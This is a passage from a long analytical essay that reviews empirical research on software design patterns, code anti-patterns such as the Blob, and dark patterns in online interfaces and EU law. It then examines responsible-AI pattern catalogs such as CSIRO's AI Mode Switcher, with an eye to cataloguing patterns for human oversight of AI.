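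Jonathan Krein, Prechelt and colleagues came closer to doing so in *A Multi-Site Joint Replication of a Design Patterns Experiment* (2016). They ran small, coordinated experiments at four universities in three countries, using only the Decorator and Abstract Factory programs. The results again differed from site to site. The researchers then looked for participant characteristics that could explain the differences, and found that accounting for experience and knowledge of the pattern resolved enough of them to draw general conclusions. These conclusions cover 126 participants from five universities and 12 companies, which evidently includes people from the earlier experiments.

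Decorator was better than the simpler design for programmers who had at least some prior knowledge of it. Abstract Factory was mostly no better or worse than its alternative, and programmers needed more knowledge or experience to benefit from it. The software writer Greg Wilson (2016) thinks the conclusions about the two patterns matter less than the demonstration that researchers can test claims about software design rigorously.

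The explanation is plausible, but Krein and colleagues analysed these characteristics after the fact, so a new experiment would have to confirm that they predict who benefits. Their analysis also left out the Observer pattern, so nobody has explained why it slowed people down in Munich and sped them up in the replication.

The finding about prior knowledge means that a pattern's context includes the people who will work with it. The Gang of Four's Applicability field describes the situation in the program but has no set place for what the next programmer must know, even though that knowledge may determine whether the pattern saves or wastes time. The entry for Random Re-reading could have the same gap if it described the scans and the software but not the radiologists' training.

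### Do shared names help?

The experiments described so far compared different designs. Other experiments kept the design the same and tested whether naming its patterns helps. These come closest to testing the claim that a catalog makes proposals comparable, because people who compare two designs first have to recognise what the designs have in common.

In *Two Controlled Experiments Assessing the Usefulness of Design Pattern Information*, Prechelt, Unger and colleagues (1997) asked students who had already learned about design patterns to change programs that contained them. All the programs had thorough comments, the notes that programmers write in code for human readers. For half of the students, the researchers added 10 to 22 lines of comments that named the patterns and marked where they were. The first experiment had 74 participants in Karlsruhe, Germany, and the second had 22 in St.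 Louis.

Each student changed two programs, one with pattern comments and one without. In Karlsruhe, 15 of 38 students with the comments fully solved the relevant part of the first program, compared with 7 of 36 without them. On the second program, the comments made no clear difference to correctness, but students who had them finished in 51.5 minutes on average instead of 57.9. In St. Louis, students with the comments took 52.1 minutes on the first program, compared with 67.5 for those without. The second program was so hard for the St. Louis students that almost none of them solved it, so their times on it mean little.

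The three favourable results all lie close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the St. Louis result rests on eight students in each group. Each is weak alone, but together they make it likely that the names helped, particularly since none of the other comparisons clearly favoured the programs without names. *Two controlled experiments assessing the usefulness of design pattern documentation* (2002), the published version of the study by Prechelt, Unger and colleagues, concludes only that students finished faster *or* made fewer errors. It also stresses that the pattern comments were redundant, since other comments already contained the same information. If so, a few familiar names helped readers find their way around a program that the other comments had already explained.

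In *Do Design Patterns Improve Communication?*, Unger and Tichy (2000) studied conversations between 15 computer science students, whom they put into pairs. One member of each pair, the "expert", had an hour to study a program's design. The expert then explained it to the partner, and the two planned changes together. The students did this once before and once after a three-month course on design patterns, and switched roles the second time.

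The researchers transcribed the conversations and counted each person's statements about the design. Before the course, one person usually dominated throughout, with little or no explanation at the start. In some pairs, the partner barely listened to the expert. After the course, the expert typically explained the design first, and then both contributed about equally. Unger and Tichy attributed the one exception to a student having been at a long party the night before.

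They acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment. Every pair took the course, so the students may have improved simply because they had done a similar exercise before or had spent three months working on programs together. Balanced conversation is also an indirect measure, because two people can contribute equally to a bad design.

More recent evidence on names supports the same conclusion. *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications*, a bachelor's thesis (Heuer, 2026), cites a 2015 experiment in which people understood code more accurately when comments or diagrams documented its patterns. The experiment found the greatest benefit for experienced developers, who presumably knew more of the names.

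In all of these experiments, the researchers or the course supplied the pattern names. The researchers never asked two programmers to independently identify the patterns in the same unlabelled program. That would have directly tested consistent classification, the second comparability condition, and they could have measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. The experiments support the weaker claim that correct labels help people who already know what the labels mean.

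### What the reviews conclude

Readers of the same experiments have drawn quite different conclusions. A chapter in O'Reilly's *Making Software* finds "strong empirical evidence" that patterns improve quality and productivity when people maintain existing programs. Budgen's *Design patterns* (2013) finds only limited evidence that the Gang of Four's patterns lead to better designs or are a useful way to pass on design knowledge.

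O'Reilly's chapter and Budgen disagree partly because they address different questions. The chapter limits its conclusion to maintenance and leaves the initial development of programs open. Budgen considers design in general, which is what the Gang of Four wrote their book for. Zhang's review shows how little research there was on design. It covers 20 studies, made up of 13 experiments and seven reports of practical experience. None of the experiments on object-oriented patterns had people develop new software. Three patterns, Composite, Observer and Visitor, received most of the attention, and eight of the 23 appeared in none of the experiments.

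*Distributed Cognition in Software Design* reports an experiment on design work, which the maintenance studies did not cover. People who used patterns produced better designs in less time and were more satisfied. It would take more than one such experiment, however, to settle a question on which those studies disagreed so often.

Zhang also surveyed people about the patterns and received 206 usable responses. Of these, 175 considered patterns useful, and 155 reported on patterns they did not consider useful. Many must have done both, so they evidently judged the patterns one by one. Combining the survey with the studies, Zhang rates Composite and Observer as generally useful. Visitor and Singleton, which ensures that a program has only one object of a certain kind, are useful but may do harm. Of twelve general claims Zhang had collected from the literature, such as that patterns improve productivity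 or help novices design better, only four held up.

Heuer reports that a systematic review in 2020 still found no consensus on whether patterns make programs easier to maintain. Some of the favourable studies have obvious weaknesses. In one, researchers examined more than 300 versions of a drawing library called JHotDraw and found that every quality they measured improved with each added pattern. But Gamma had helped develop the library as a teaching example, so it probably contains unusually good uses of patterns.

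Heuer's own study concerns Rust, a newer programming language that detects many errors before a program runs. Heuer rewrote three components of real applications at the German retailer OTTO using two patterns that suit the language. The first, typestate, makes each state of an object a separate type, so the compiler rejects, for example, a program that tries to send a message through a closed channel. Typestate made the components less error-prone and easier to test, but the additional code could make them harder to read. The second, newtype, wraps a plain value such as a number in its own type, so that nobody can confuse a price with a product code. It brought large benefits with few drawbacks.

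These are encouraging results from a small case study. Heuer assessed the code with benchmarks, automatic analysis and expert interviews, but did not compare it with an equally careful rewrite of the same components without the patterns, so some of the improvement may have come from the rewriting itself.

### Patterns as missing language features

In a 1996 talk, the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that many of the Gang of Four's patterns are needed only because languages such as C++ lack certain features. He counted 16 of the 23 as simpler or invisible in the more flexible languages Lisp and Dylan.

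Strategy is an easy example. Suppose a program sorts a list of customers, sometimes by name and sometimes by date. The sorting code needs a rule for comparing two customers. In the C++ of the time, a programmer following the pattern would define a general class for comparison rules, write a special class for each rule and pass the sorting code an object of one of them. In Lisp, a function is a value like any other, so the programmer just passes the comparison function. The Gang of Four take several pages to describe a technique that is too ordinary in Lisp for anyone to think of naming it.

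In a paper that Heuer discusses, Baumgartner and colleagues argue, as Norvig does, that some patterns mainly make up for constructs that a language lacks. Such a pattern can become obsolete in a language that has the construct. If they and Norvig are right, frequent use of the pattern is partly a sign that the language is deficient.

The Gang of Four had conceded much of this in their book, writing that their patterns assume the features of Smalltalk and C++. For older kinds of languages, they wrote, they might have included inheritance, a standard feature of object-oriented languages, as a pattern. Defenders of patterns can add that the design decision remains even when the code becomes trivial. A Lisp programmer still has to decide whether the comparison rule should be replaceable, and may want a word for that decision when discussing it with colleagues.

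Better languages also don't seem to make patterns entirely unnecessary. Heuer cites a 2023 study that found four recurring patterns in Rust code, and the typestate pattern depends on the kind of type checking Rust provides. As languages improve, they build in old patterns, and programmers find new ones for the remaining problems.

Norvig's argument therefore weakens the case for a permanent catalog more than the case for patterns themselves. Each entry should name the tools it assumes, so that readers can tell when it is out of date. Oversight patterns could also become outdated. For example, a pattern for reviewing an AI system's commands one at a time would be much less useful if people could reliably undo every command.

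### What wide adoption shows

Design patterns are common in software. Prechelt and colleagues cite a 1997 count of the classes in two well-known program libraries. In Java's toolkit for windows and buttons, 74% of all classes took part in some design pattern. The figure was 66% in a version of NeXTSTEP, the system that later became the basis of Apple's macOS.

That version of NeXTSTEP dates from 1990, several years before the Gang of Four's book, so its programmers arrived at the patterns without the catalog. This is good evidence that the Gang of Four described solutions that recur, as the Known Uses field is meant to show. It also means we can't conclude from finding patterns in a program that the catalog helped anyone write it.

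Programmers' use of the catalog is better evidence of its value to them. Riehle (2010), drawing on years as a developer and consultant, found that people in industry used patterns mainly to communicate, to write code by hand and to document their systems. Communication and documentation both rely on names and descriptions, which fits the documentation experiments. Programmers probably would not have kept a shared vocabulary for decades if it didn't help them talk to each other.

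But a vocabulary can spread without improving the things it describes. People learn patterns from textbooks and colleagues, and may then use them where a simpler design would do. Most of the professionals in the 2004 replication could not or would not use Visitor, although it is in the most famous catalog in software. Rebecca Wirfs-Brock, who writes patterns herself, observes in *stop writing patterns* that most developers want specific advice, while pattern descriptions are intentionally abstract, and she wonders whether patterns are the best way to convey design knowledge. Most of the experiments were too small to test Alexander's worry that the patterns don't combine into coherent programs.

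The Gang of Four's template makes patterns partly comparable, because someone choosing between Decorator and another pattern can read their Consequences fields side by side. But those fields describe benefits and drawbacks only in words, and nobody could have predicted from them that Decorator would save 17 minutes on one task and lead six of 14 engineers to make errors on another. The researchers got those figures by writing a second version of each program and comparing both versions on the same tasks with the same measures. A catalog of oversight patterns would need similar experiments that test two arrangements against the same harmful actions and record how experienced the reviewers were.

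## Anti-patterns in program code and in user interfaces

In 1995, a year after the Gang of Four published their catalog of good solutions, the programmer Andrew Koenig coined the word "antipattern" in an article to describe something that looks like a solution but doesn't solve the problem. Obvious blunders don't qualify, and they hardly need a catalog, since few people find them tempting.

In 1998 William Brown and three co-authors published *AntiPatterns*, which popularised the idea and extended it to the management of software projects. In Death by Planning, for example, a team puts too much effort into plans. For each failure, the book describes the forces that lead people to repeat it and a "refactored solution", a remedy that has worked in practice. *Refactoring* a program means reorganising its code without changing what it does.

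Knowing the causes of an anti-pattern could help readers notice it before they adopt it. For the invented entry Waiting for Complaints, the cause might be that the hospital already has a system for reporting incidents, so relying on it takes no extra work.

Describing an anti-pattern can help prevent it only if people recognise it, it does real harm, and someone who could fix it wants to. Researchers have examined these conditions for bad designs in program code and deceptive designs in online shops and apps, with rather different results.

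### The Blob and Spaghetti Code

The *Blob* is a class that does nearly all the work in a program while the classes around it mainly store data. In a clinic's booking program, the classes for patients, doctors and rooms might hold only names and numbers, while a class called ClinicManager makes the appointments, sends the reminders and prints the bills. A programmer who wants to change the reminders has to find the reminder code among the code for appointments and bills. The remedy is to split ClinicManager into smaller classes and move some of its operations into the classes that hold the data.

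In an object-oriented program, *Spaghetti Code* means a few objects with very long operations that run through a process from start to finish. The program works like one long list of instructions, so programmers can't easily reuse or replace a part of it.

*A Large Scale Empirical Study of the Impact of Spaghetti Code* (Politowski, Khomh and colleagues, 2020) reviews studies that disagree on whether anti-patterns develop gradually. One would expect a Blob to grow slowly, because the class that already does everything is the easiest place to put the next feature. Chatzigeorgiou and Manakos found that many anti-patterns in two open-source programs did arrive with newly added operations. But Tufano and colleagues analysed 200 open-source projects for "code smells", signs in the code that suggest a design problem, and concluded that programmers introduce them when they first create a piece of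 code. If they are right, a catalog entry that warns against gradual growth comes too late for most readers.

### Turning a description into a rule

Searching a program of a thousand classes for Blobs by hand is impractical, so researchers use detectors that replace the verbal description with numbers. A detector might count a class's operations to test whether it does nearly all the work. It might also calculate what share of the operations in the surrounding classes only read or save a value, to test whether those classes mainly store data. A rule then combines the numbers, for example by flagging every class that has more than 40 operations and works with at least three classes that mainly store data.

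Such a rule gives the same answer every time, unlike human readers. But the number 40 isn't in the description of the Blob, so another programmer could accept the same description, set the limit at 60 and get a much shorter list. Some detectors instead estimate how likely a class is to be a Blob, but their users still have to decide which probability is high enough to act on.

Politowski and colleagues used a rule-based detector called DETEX and checked its results by hand. They found at least two cases of Spaghetti Code in JHotDraw, the drawing library that Gamma had helped develop to teach design patterns. Evidently, a program can contain many good patterns and still have some anti-patterns.

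Checking by hand works only if people agree on what they are looking for. Politowski and colleagues cite a review by Santos and colleagues that found low agreement between people asked to spot code smells and no strong evidence for using smells to judge a design. Disagreement is a problem for detectors too, because if two experts disagree about which classes are Blobs, a detector can't match both, and its score depends on whose list the researchers treat as correct.

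Scores also depend on the test cases. In one study, machine-learning detectors identified four kinds of code smell with 95% accuracy. Nucci and colleagues repeated the study with a larger data set, and according to Politowski and colleagues, the detectors were 90% less accurate. An oversight catalog could have the same problem if its authors tested a rule for Waiting for Complaints only on hospitals that clearly did or didn't have that anti-pattern.

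### One occurrence or two

Politowski and colleagues also tested whether the two anti-patterns make programs harder to understand. They combined earlier experiments in Montréal with new ones in Ottawa and in Potenza, Italy. Altogether 133 participants, mostly students, completed 372 tasks.

Each participant worked on parts of two real programs. One part contained the anti-pattern. In the other, the researchers had removed any anti-patterns by hand, for instance by splitting a Blob into smaller classes, so the experiments tested the remedy as well as the anti-pattern. Participants answered questions such as where the program carries out a certain task or what data a certain object gives access to. The researchers recorded the time taken, the share of correct answers and the participants' own rating of their effort from 0 to 100.

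In the Montréal experiments, each with 24 participants, one Blob or one case of Spaghetti Code made no significant difference, but one of each together did. The code in Ottawa and Potenza contained two Blobs or two cases of Spaghetti Code. The averages from these two cities show a clear effect:

| Measure | Without the anti-pattern | With two occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Blob: time | 155.1 s | 234.5 s |
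| Blob: correct answers | 60.3% | 38.3% |
| Blob: effort | 52.6 | 62.4 |
| Spaghetti Code: time | 184.5 s | 257.5 s |
| Spaghetti Code: correct answers | 52.8% | 27.5% |
| Spaghetti Code: effort | 55.6 | 65.4 |

Two Blobs raised the average time by 51%, and two cases of Spaghetti Code raised it by 40%. Politowski and colleagues report 34% for the Blob because they divided the difference by the longer time, although they divided by the shorter time for Spaghetti Code. They therefore conclude that Spaghetti Code slows people down slightly more, but their own averages show that the Blob does. The drop in correct answers is more worrying than the delay, because a programmer who misunderstands the code may introduce an error without noticing.

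These averages combine very different results from the two cities. In Ottawa the anti-patterns clearly made people slower and less accurate. In Potenza the effect was faint, and participants even reported slightly less effort with Spaghetti Code. The Potenza students rated their software engineering skills lower, though not their knowledge of Java. Politowski and colleagues suggest that skilled programmers benefit more from clean code. That would fit the finding that Decorator helped mainly programmers who already knew it, but the Ottawa and Potenza groups also differed in country, university and course.

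The contrast between one occurrence and two is also uncertain, because the Montréal experiments used different programs and different people, and 24 participants may be too few to reveal a small effect. To test whether the second Blob makes the difference, researchers would have to give similar participants versions of the same program with no Blobs, one Blob and two Blobs.

Still, the possibility matters for a catalog, because catalogs describe failures one at a time. Oizumi and colleagues, whom Politowski and colleagues cite, studied more than 2,200 clusters of related flaws in seven systems. They found that a single code smell seldom indicates a design problem, while two or more together usually do. A hospital might get by with Waiting for Complaints as long as its radiologists still see many of the scans for other reasons, but the same habit could be dangerous without that accidental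 check.

### Bad classes or merely big ones

Khomh and colleagues examined 13 anti-patterns in 54 releases of four real programs and found that classes with an anti-pattern were more likely to change and to need corrections, which is another reason to take the Blob seriously.

However, a Blob is large almost by definition, and a larger class has more lines that can contain a mistake. Sjøberg and colleagues hired six developers, who modified 298 files, and found that code smells had no consistent effect on the developers' effort after allowing for file size. Olbrich and colleagues followed three systems over seven to ten years. Once they allowed for size, classes resembling the Blob needed fewer changes and had fewer faults than other classes.

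The Blob may still be harmful, because it may do its harm through its size, which splitting it into smaller classes would reduce. But if size explains most of the damage, a programmer could count lines instead of using the catalog. Anyone who proposes an oversight anti-pattern should check for an equally simple explanation. For example, if hospitals that wait for complaints miss more errors only because they employ fewer radiologists, they need more radiologists rather than a named anti-pattern.

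There is little sign that naming anti-patterns has led programmers to remove them. In the projects that Tufano and colleagues analysed, 80% of the code smells stayed in the code, and programmers removed only 9% by refactoring them directly. Another group studied 12,922 refactorings in three open-source systems and found that programmers rarely aimed them at anti-patterns.

Programmers may have good reasons for this. Rewriting a class takes time and can introduce new errors, while the benefit goes to whoever has to read it later, which may be no one. The figures also leave out anti-patterns that programmers avoided from the start because they knew the names. A better test would be to teach the 1998 catalog to half of a group of programmers, ask everyone to design the same program, and compare the number of Blobs in the two halves' designs.

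### Brignull's list of tricks

In 2010 the designer Harry Brignull registered darkpatterns.org and began listing tricks that lead people to buy or sign up for things they didn't intend to. The list grew to a dozen types with memorable names. A *Roach Motel* is easy to get into and hard to get out of, like some premium subscriptions. *Sneak into Basket* adds a product to the customer's order without asking. *Confirmshaming* makes people feel bad about refusing, for instance with a button reading "No thanks, I like paying full price".

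Unlike the Blob, these *dark patterns* benefit the companies that use them. A Blob makes work harder for the programmers who maintain it, so they have a reason to avoid it once they can recognise it. A subscription that is hard to cancel annoys the customer but earns the company money. For the company it is a solution that works, and a manager could use Brignull's list to find designs to copy. Greenberg and colleagues therefore separated dark patterns from antipatterns in their own catalog, reserving "antipatterns" for designs whose side effects on users are unintentional.

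Oversight failures could be accidental or deliberate. A hospital may wait for complaints because nobody has thought of an alternative. A software supplier may prefer oversight that finds few errors in its product. Naming that problem wouldn't make the supplier fix it, but the name would be more useful to the hospital that buys the software, or to an inspector.

### Counting dark patterns in 11,000 shops

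For years researchers had examples of dark patterns but didn't know how common they were. Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, built a program that opened product pages, chose a size or colour, put the product in the basket and tried to check out, saving the text from each step. It collected about 53,000 product pages from 11,286 English-language shops.

The program cut the pages into about 13 million pieces of text. After removing duplicates, it sorted the rest into 10,277 groups of similar wording, so that a researcher could look at all the low-stock warnings together. One researcher picked out 1,768 groups for closer review. Two researchers then independently searched 200 of these for dark patterns and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, which is good agreement. After the team discussed the disagreements, one researcher went through the remaining groups alone.

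Mathur and colleagues found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11% of the sites they checked. Popular shops were more likely to have them. Almost three quarters of the patterns were low-stock messages (632), countdown timers (393) or messages about what other customers were doing (313).

The true number is probably higher, because the program read only text and would have missed a refusal button in pale grey. In a trial, it also reached the checkout for only 66 of 100 products. These missed checkouts make the types hard to compare. The researchers found only five cases of Hidden Costs, in which extra charges appear just before payment, a stage the program often failed to reach.

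A low-stock message may also be true, and if a shop really has two coats left, many customers would like to know. Mathur and colleagues therefore revisited sites with changing messages every four hours for five days to check, for example, whether a countdown restarted after reaching zero. They identified 234 patterns on 183 sites as deceptive, about 13% of the 1,818 they had found. Some of the others may also have been deceptive, since outsiders often can't check a claim about stock, but the full count includes many patterns that weren't shown to be.

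Mathur and colleagues also described each type by whether it burdens some choices more than others, hides its influence, creates false beliefs, withholds or delays information, or limits the available choices. Sneak into Basket, for instance, is at least partly deceptive and hides information, but its effect is not hidden because the customer can see the extra product in the basket. These five characteristics make it possible to compare designs with different names. They don't measure the damage, so a trick that costs someone five dollars can have the same characteristics as one that costs five hundred.

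### Too many names

By then several groups were writing their own lists. *Defending Against the Dark Arts* (2023) counts 69 types in eight academic works. Regulators added more. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates privacy authorities in the EU, named 21 patterns in its guidance on social media, but researchers had already described most of them under other names. Someone searching for earlier work on "skipping", for example, would have missed the work on "sneaking".

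The boundaries of dark patterns were vague too. *Beyond Dark Patterns* (2023) proposes a test under which a design is a dark pattern if it lacks something people can expect from a standard version and the difference benefits the company at the user's expense. A countdown timer normally means that the offer ends at zero. A timer that restarts breaks that expectation and earns the shop extra sales, so it is a dark pattern. The test works well for timers, but somebody has to define the standard. If most shops made cancellation difficult, a company could argue that customers should expect it.

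Another complaint was that names such as "Roach Motel" label a design as bad before anyone has shown what it does. Mathur and colleagues called a similar type "Hard to Cancel", which an investigator can check by trying to cancel. Critics also object to the word "dark". *Theorizing Deception* (2024) calls it less accurate than "deceptive" and notes that it equates darkness with badness when people also use the word for skin colour. Brignull himself now prefers "deceptive design".

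Early definitions had a similar problem, because they attributed bad intentions to the designer. The Dutch consumer authority ACM (2023) published several definitions side by side. In 2013 Brignull wrote of interfaces "carefully crafted to trick users", while a Californian law of 2020 uses the effect on the user, "regardless of a business's intent". The change helps investigators, who can test an interface but can rarely prove what its designer intended.

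### From 262 entries to 64 types

Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*, tried to bring the lists together. An *ontology* in this sense is an organised set of concepts with defined relations between them. They took ten lists, five from regulators and five from Brignull and academics, and copied out all 262 entries. They traced where each one had first appeared, grouped those that meant the same thing, and ended up with 64 types on three levels:

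- Five *high-level* patterns are general strategies, such as Obstruction, which makes something harder than it needs to be.
- Twenty-five *meso-level* patterns are ways of pursuing a strategy. Roach Motel, for example, is a form of Obstruction.
- Thirty-four *low-level* patterns are specific designs that people or programs could detect. One of these is Immortal Accounts, a kind of Roach Motel.

Some apparent disagreements arise because researchers label patterns at different levels. One researcher may find Obstruction in an app while another finds an Immortal Account, and both can be right.

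Gray and colleagues also used the same formula for every definition at a given level. A meso-level definition states what the user expects and what happens instead. In Roach Motel, for example, the user expects an action to be as easy to undo as it was to take, but finds that it isn't. This largely answers the complaint about names, because the definition describes the design whatever the name implies. They kept the term "dark patterns" because they found no other term that covers deception, manipulation and coercion together.

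The formula also makes some boundaries clearer, such as the one for scarcity claims. Users expect information about a product's availability to be accurate, so a true low-stock message should not count. Mathur and colleagues counted every low-stock message they found, whether or not it was true. An investigator who applies the newer definition therefore has to check the actual stock.

No one yet knows whether different people would apply the definitions in the same way. Gray and colleagues each reviewed the entries alone, then discussed them until they agreed. They also showed 30 draft definitions to an online community of dark pattern researchers, lawyers and regulators, and more than ten members commented, mostly with approval. Gray and colleagues say that formal evaluation remains to be done, and they report no figure comparable to Mathur's 0.74. Even that figure measured whether two researchers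 spotted the same dark patterns, not whether they assigned them to the same types.

Some cases are hard to classify. A study of social media described "engaging strategies", which keep people entertained for as long as possible. Gray and colleagues already had an Attention Capture pattern under the strategy Forced Action, but parts of the description fit better under Social Engineering. Two assessors could easily choose different headings, as with the factory inspector Manheim and Homewood describe.

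### The names reach the law

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The Commission may issue guidelines on specific practices, including repeatedly asking people for a choice they have already made. Gray and colleagues match this practice with their pattern Nagging.

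The article's text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* makes a large exception for practices that already fall under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices or its data protection regulation. A fake countdown timer in an online shop would normally fall under the directive. Many of the designs that Mathur and colleagues counted are therefore outside the best-known European ban on dark patterns, although older law may forbid them.

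*Dark patterns and the EU digital services act* tries to connect the catalog with the legal wording. It assigns each of the ontology's 59 meso-level and low-level patterns to one of three ways of violating a user's autonomy, and derives eight features of a design that help explain why it might break Article 25. If a regulator finds a Privacy Maze, in which users must click through many pages to find a setting, this mapping could help them choose the right legal argument.

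Authorities can also act against a design without using its catalog name. The EU Court of Justice ruled that pre-selected consent, which Gray and colleagues classify under Bad Defaults, violates data protection law. They found that few legal decisions mention dark patterns and that those that do usually do so only in general terms. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X 120 million euros, partly because users could buy the blue checkmark that once marked verified accounts. Two months later the Commission issued preliminary findings on TikTok's design. University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) explains that the Digital Services Act treats a platform's design, as well as its content, as a possible source of risk to society. A regulator who takes this approach has to show that the design creates the risk, whether or not any catalog lists that design.

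The names have been more visible in campaigners' work. Mohanlal (2025) examined six large platforms for the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom. She reported, for example, that Facebook makes deleting an account extremely complicated, which she calls a Roach Motel. She found more deceptive patterns, including fake scarcity, on Shein than on the other shopping platforms she examined. In *New research shows online platforms use manipulative design to influence users* (2025), published by EDRi, the group says that the findings point to possible breaches of Article 25. The tricks Brignull named were clearly still in use fifteen years after his list, but without earlier figures for the same platforms, nobody can say whether they had become rarer.

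On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that Article 10 would ban deceptive and manipulative interfaces in general, while an annex lists dark patterns that companies may never use. A leaked draft had named ten designs (Euronews, *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows*, 2026). The Commission could later add digital practices to the annex without the full legislative process. Sibony and her colleagues, including Cristiana Santos, a co-author of the ontology, welcome this power but want it to cover offline practices too.

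The annex would be a catalog of anti-patterns with legal force. An authority would only have to show that a design matches an entry, without arguing each time that it distorts people's decisions. Companies would have a reason to avoid even profitable designs if they were listed. EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) reports that a companion proposal would let the Commission impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in large cases. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree to both proposals.

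During the public consultation, Apple, Google, TikTok and others objected that existing law already deals with these harms (Goutbeek, 2025, *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech*). They have a point, as the ruling on pre-selected consent shows. But the Commission blames both legal uncertainty and weak enforcement, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act* page. A list of banned designs should reduce the uncertainty, but it will improve enforcement only if authorities have the staff and the will to use it.

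### What later researchers could build on

Research on the Blob advanced when researchers could repeat earlier work. Politowski and colleagues reused the Montréal team's questions and measures, studied open-source programs, and published their files. When their results differed between Ottawa and Potenza, readers could at least see that the difference did not come from how the researchers had measured them. The name helped much less where researchers lacked shared methods and data. In a review of studies from 1990 to 2017, Sobrinho and colleagues blame contradictory findings on different interpretations of anti-patterns and a lack of shared data and tools.

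The best evidence of progress on dark patterns is in the vocabulary. Brignull's website gave no sources for its patterns and did not relate them to each other, so later authors could easily rename an old pattern by accident. Gray and colleagues give the origin of each pattern, keep numbered versions and describe how to add new patterns. An author compares a proposed pattern with the existing definitions, then decides whether it repeats one, broadens one or is new.

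They tried this on a study of Japanese apps. The study had described "Untranslation", in which part of an app is in a language its users don't know, and they broadened the existing pattern "Wrong Language" to include it. They added the study's "Alphabet Soup", in which the wording makes important functions hard to understand, as a new entry, so the study extended the catalog instead of starting another list.

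Other researchers have reused these tools. *A Comparative Study of How People With and Without ADHD* (2025) draws on the ontology for background and uses Mathur's characteristics to test how well people recognise and avoid dark patterns on social media. Researchers can ask other groups the same questions in future studies and compare the answers.

Research on dark patterns has no shared measure of harm like the time and correct answers in the Blob experiments. Most of the large studies count designs, which doesn't measure how much money or privacy people lose. Counts could still show whether the bans work. Mathur and colleagues published their program so others could repeat the measurement. Researchers could run it on the same shops before and after the Digital Fairness Act takes effect, and include shops that sell only outside the EU to estimate what would have happened without the law.

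## Pattern catalogs for responsible AI

Elish and Hwang's *An AI Pattern Language* uses Alexander's format to describe how people in the AI industry deal with the social effects of their products. The book comes from the research institute Data & Society, and its patterns are based on interviews with engineers, designers, founders, investors and others who build or sell AI systems.

Some of the patterns contradict each other. In "Establish a Catch and Release Data Pattern", the founder of a facial recognition company says that its software estimates a shopper's age and sex and then deletes the image. In "Ignore the Anxiety Around Privacy", another founder dismisses privacy as "a historical construct". Elish and Hwang could include both because they wanted to record how practitioners respond to these problems, and they call the book an experiment. The book is therefore weak evidence of which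 responses work.

In the pattern Always Ask: Who is Being Made the Hero?, an engineer wonders how to let software act by itself "under the hood" while its users still feel in control. This design may make the software easier to sell, but it might be an anti-pattern in an oversight catalog, because people who feel in control but cannot intervene are poor overseers.

### A catalog compiled from the literature

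*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is based on published sources instead of interviews. The researchers, who worked at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, wanted to help people act on ethical principles such as fairness and accountability. Many organisations had published such principles, but the researchers thought they were little more than truisms without practical advice.

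The team searched five academic search engines and Google for responsible AI solutions up to the end of July 2022. They left out works that discussed only principles or only algorithms, and kept 205 academic items and 69 from companies, governments and other practitioners. They treated each company as one item, so Microsoft counted once although its website offered 13 relevant tools.

They then turned the solutions they found into patterns. For example, a few papers described protecting privacy by training a model on many separate devices, so the data never had to leave them. This became the pattern Federated Learner. For each pattern, the team filled in seven main fields: context, problem, solution, benefits, drawbacks, related patterns and known uses.

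Some of the known uses came from an extra manual search. This is a reasonable way to find illustrations, but the examples are weak evidence that a pattern works, because someone who looks for examples of a solution will usually find a few, and companies rarely publicize the products in which it failed.

Lu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services*, counted 63 patterns in an early version of the catalog:

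- 24 *governance* patterns for regulators, managers and project teams, such as setting up an ethics committee.
- 17 *process* patterns for the work of developing a system, such as testing it against ethical requirements.
- 22 *product* patterns for features of the system itself, such as a switch that turns the AI off. (Their list names only 21 of these.)

The current version is a website, CSIRO's *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*. It still has 24 governance patterns, but CSIRO has added groups for human-AI interaction and for particular ethical principles. CSIRO has also mapped the catalog to the EU's AI Act and to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The website gives no total, but an overview from CSIRO (2025) lists the number as "60+", so the catalog has probably changed more in wording and organisation than in size.

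### The AI Mode Switcher

CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher* is the entry that deals most directly with human control of a running system. It describes a switch that lets users turn the AI part of a system on and off as needed while the system is running, so the architect doesn't have to decide in advance when the system should rely on AI. In an emergency, it works as a kill switch, for example by turning off a car's automated driving and disconnecting the car from the internet.

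The same solution includes several other ways to intervene:

- In critical situations, a human expert can approve or override a decision before the system carries it out.
- A fallback can return the system to the state it was in before a decision.
- A built-in guard can restrict the AI to conditions that somebody has defined beforehand.
- Users can report complaints, failures and near misses.

Baum and Laux would put these in different classes. The expert who must approve a decision is a gate, and the driver who can turn off the automation is a switch. Whoever defines the guard's conditions sets limits in advance. Complaints can change only what the system does later. The fallback doesn't fit neatly into any of their classes, because it undoes a decision that has already taken effect. Someone who knows only that a system has an AI Mode Switcher therefore knows very little about who can stop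 what, or when.

According to CSIRO, the switch increases users' trust in the system and lets them contest or override its decisions. CSIRO also lists two drawbacks. Performance depends heavily on the parts of the system that don't use AI, and the switch may cause problems in real-time systems, especially if someone keeps turning the AI on and off.

The warning about real time is odd given that the known uses are all road vehicles, where a second's delay can matter. They are Tesla's Autopilot, Waymo's self-driving cars with safety drivers, and a self-driving minibus from the Chinese company Baidu. Three cases from three companies would meet the usual minimum for calling a solution recurrent. But the entry doesn't include data on how often drivers took over or how often this prevented an accident, or any examples from hospitals, banks or offices.

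The listed drawbacks also leave out probably the main risk for oversight, which is that nobody uses the switch in time. An attendant who has watched a minibus drive faultlessly for weeks may be looking elsewhere when it makes a mistake. Or nobody in the vehicle may be able to drive, as on Manheim and Homewood's school run.

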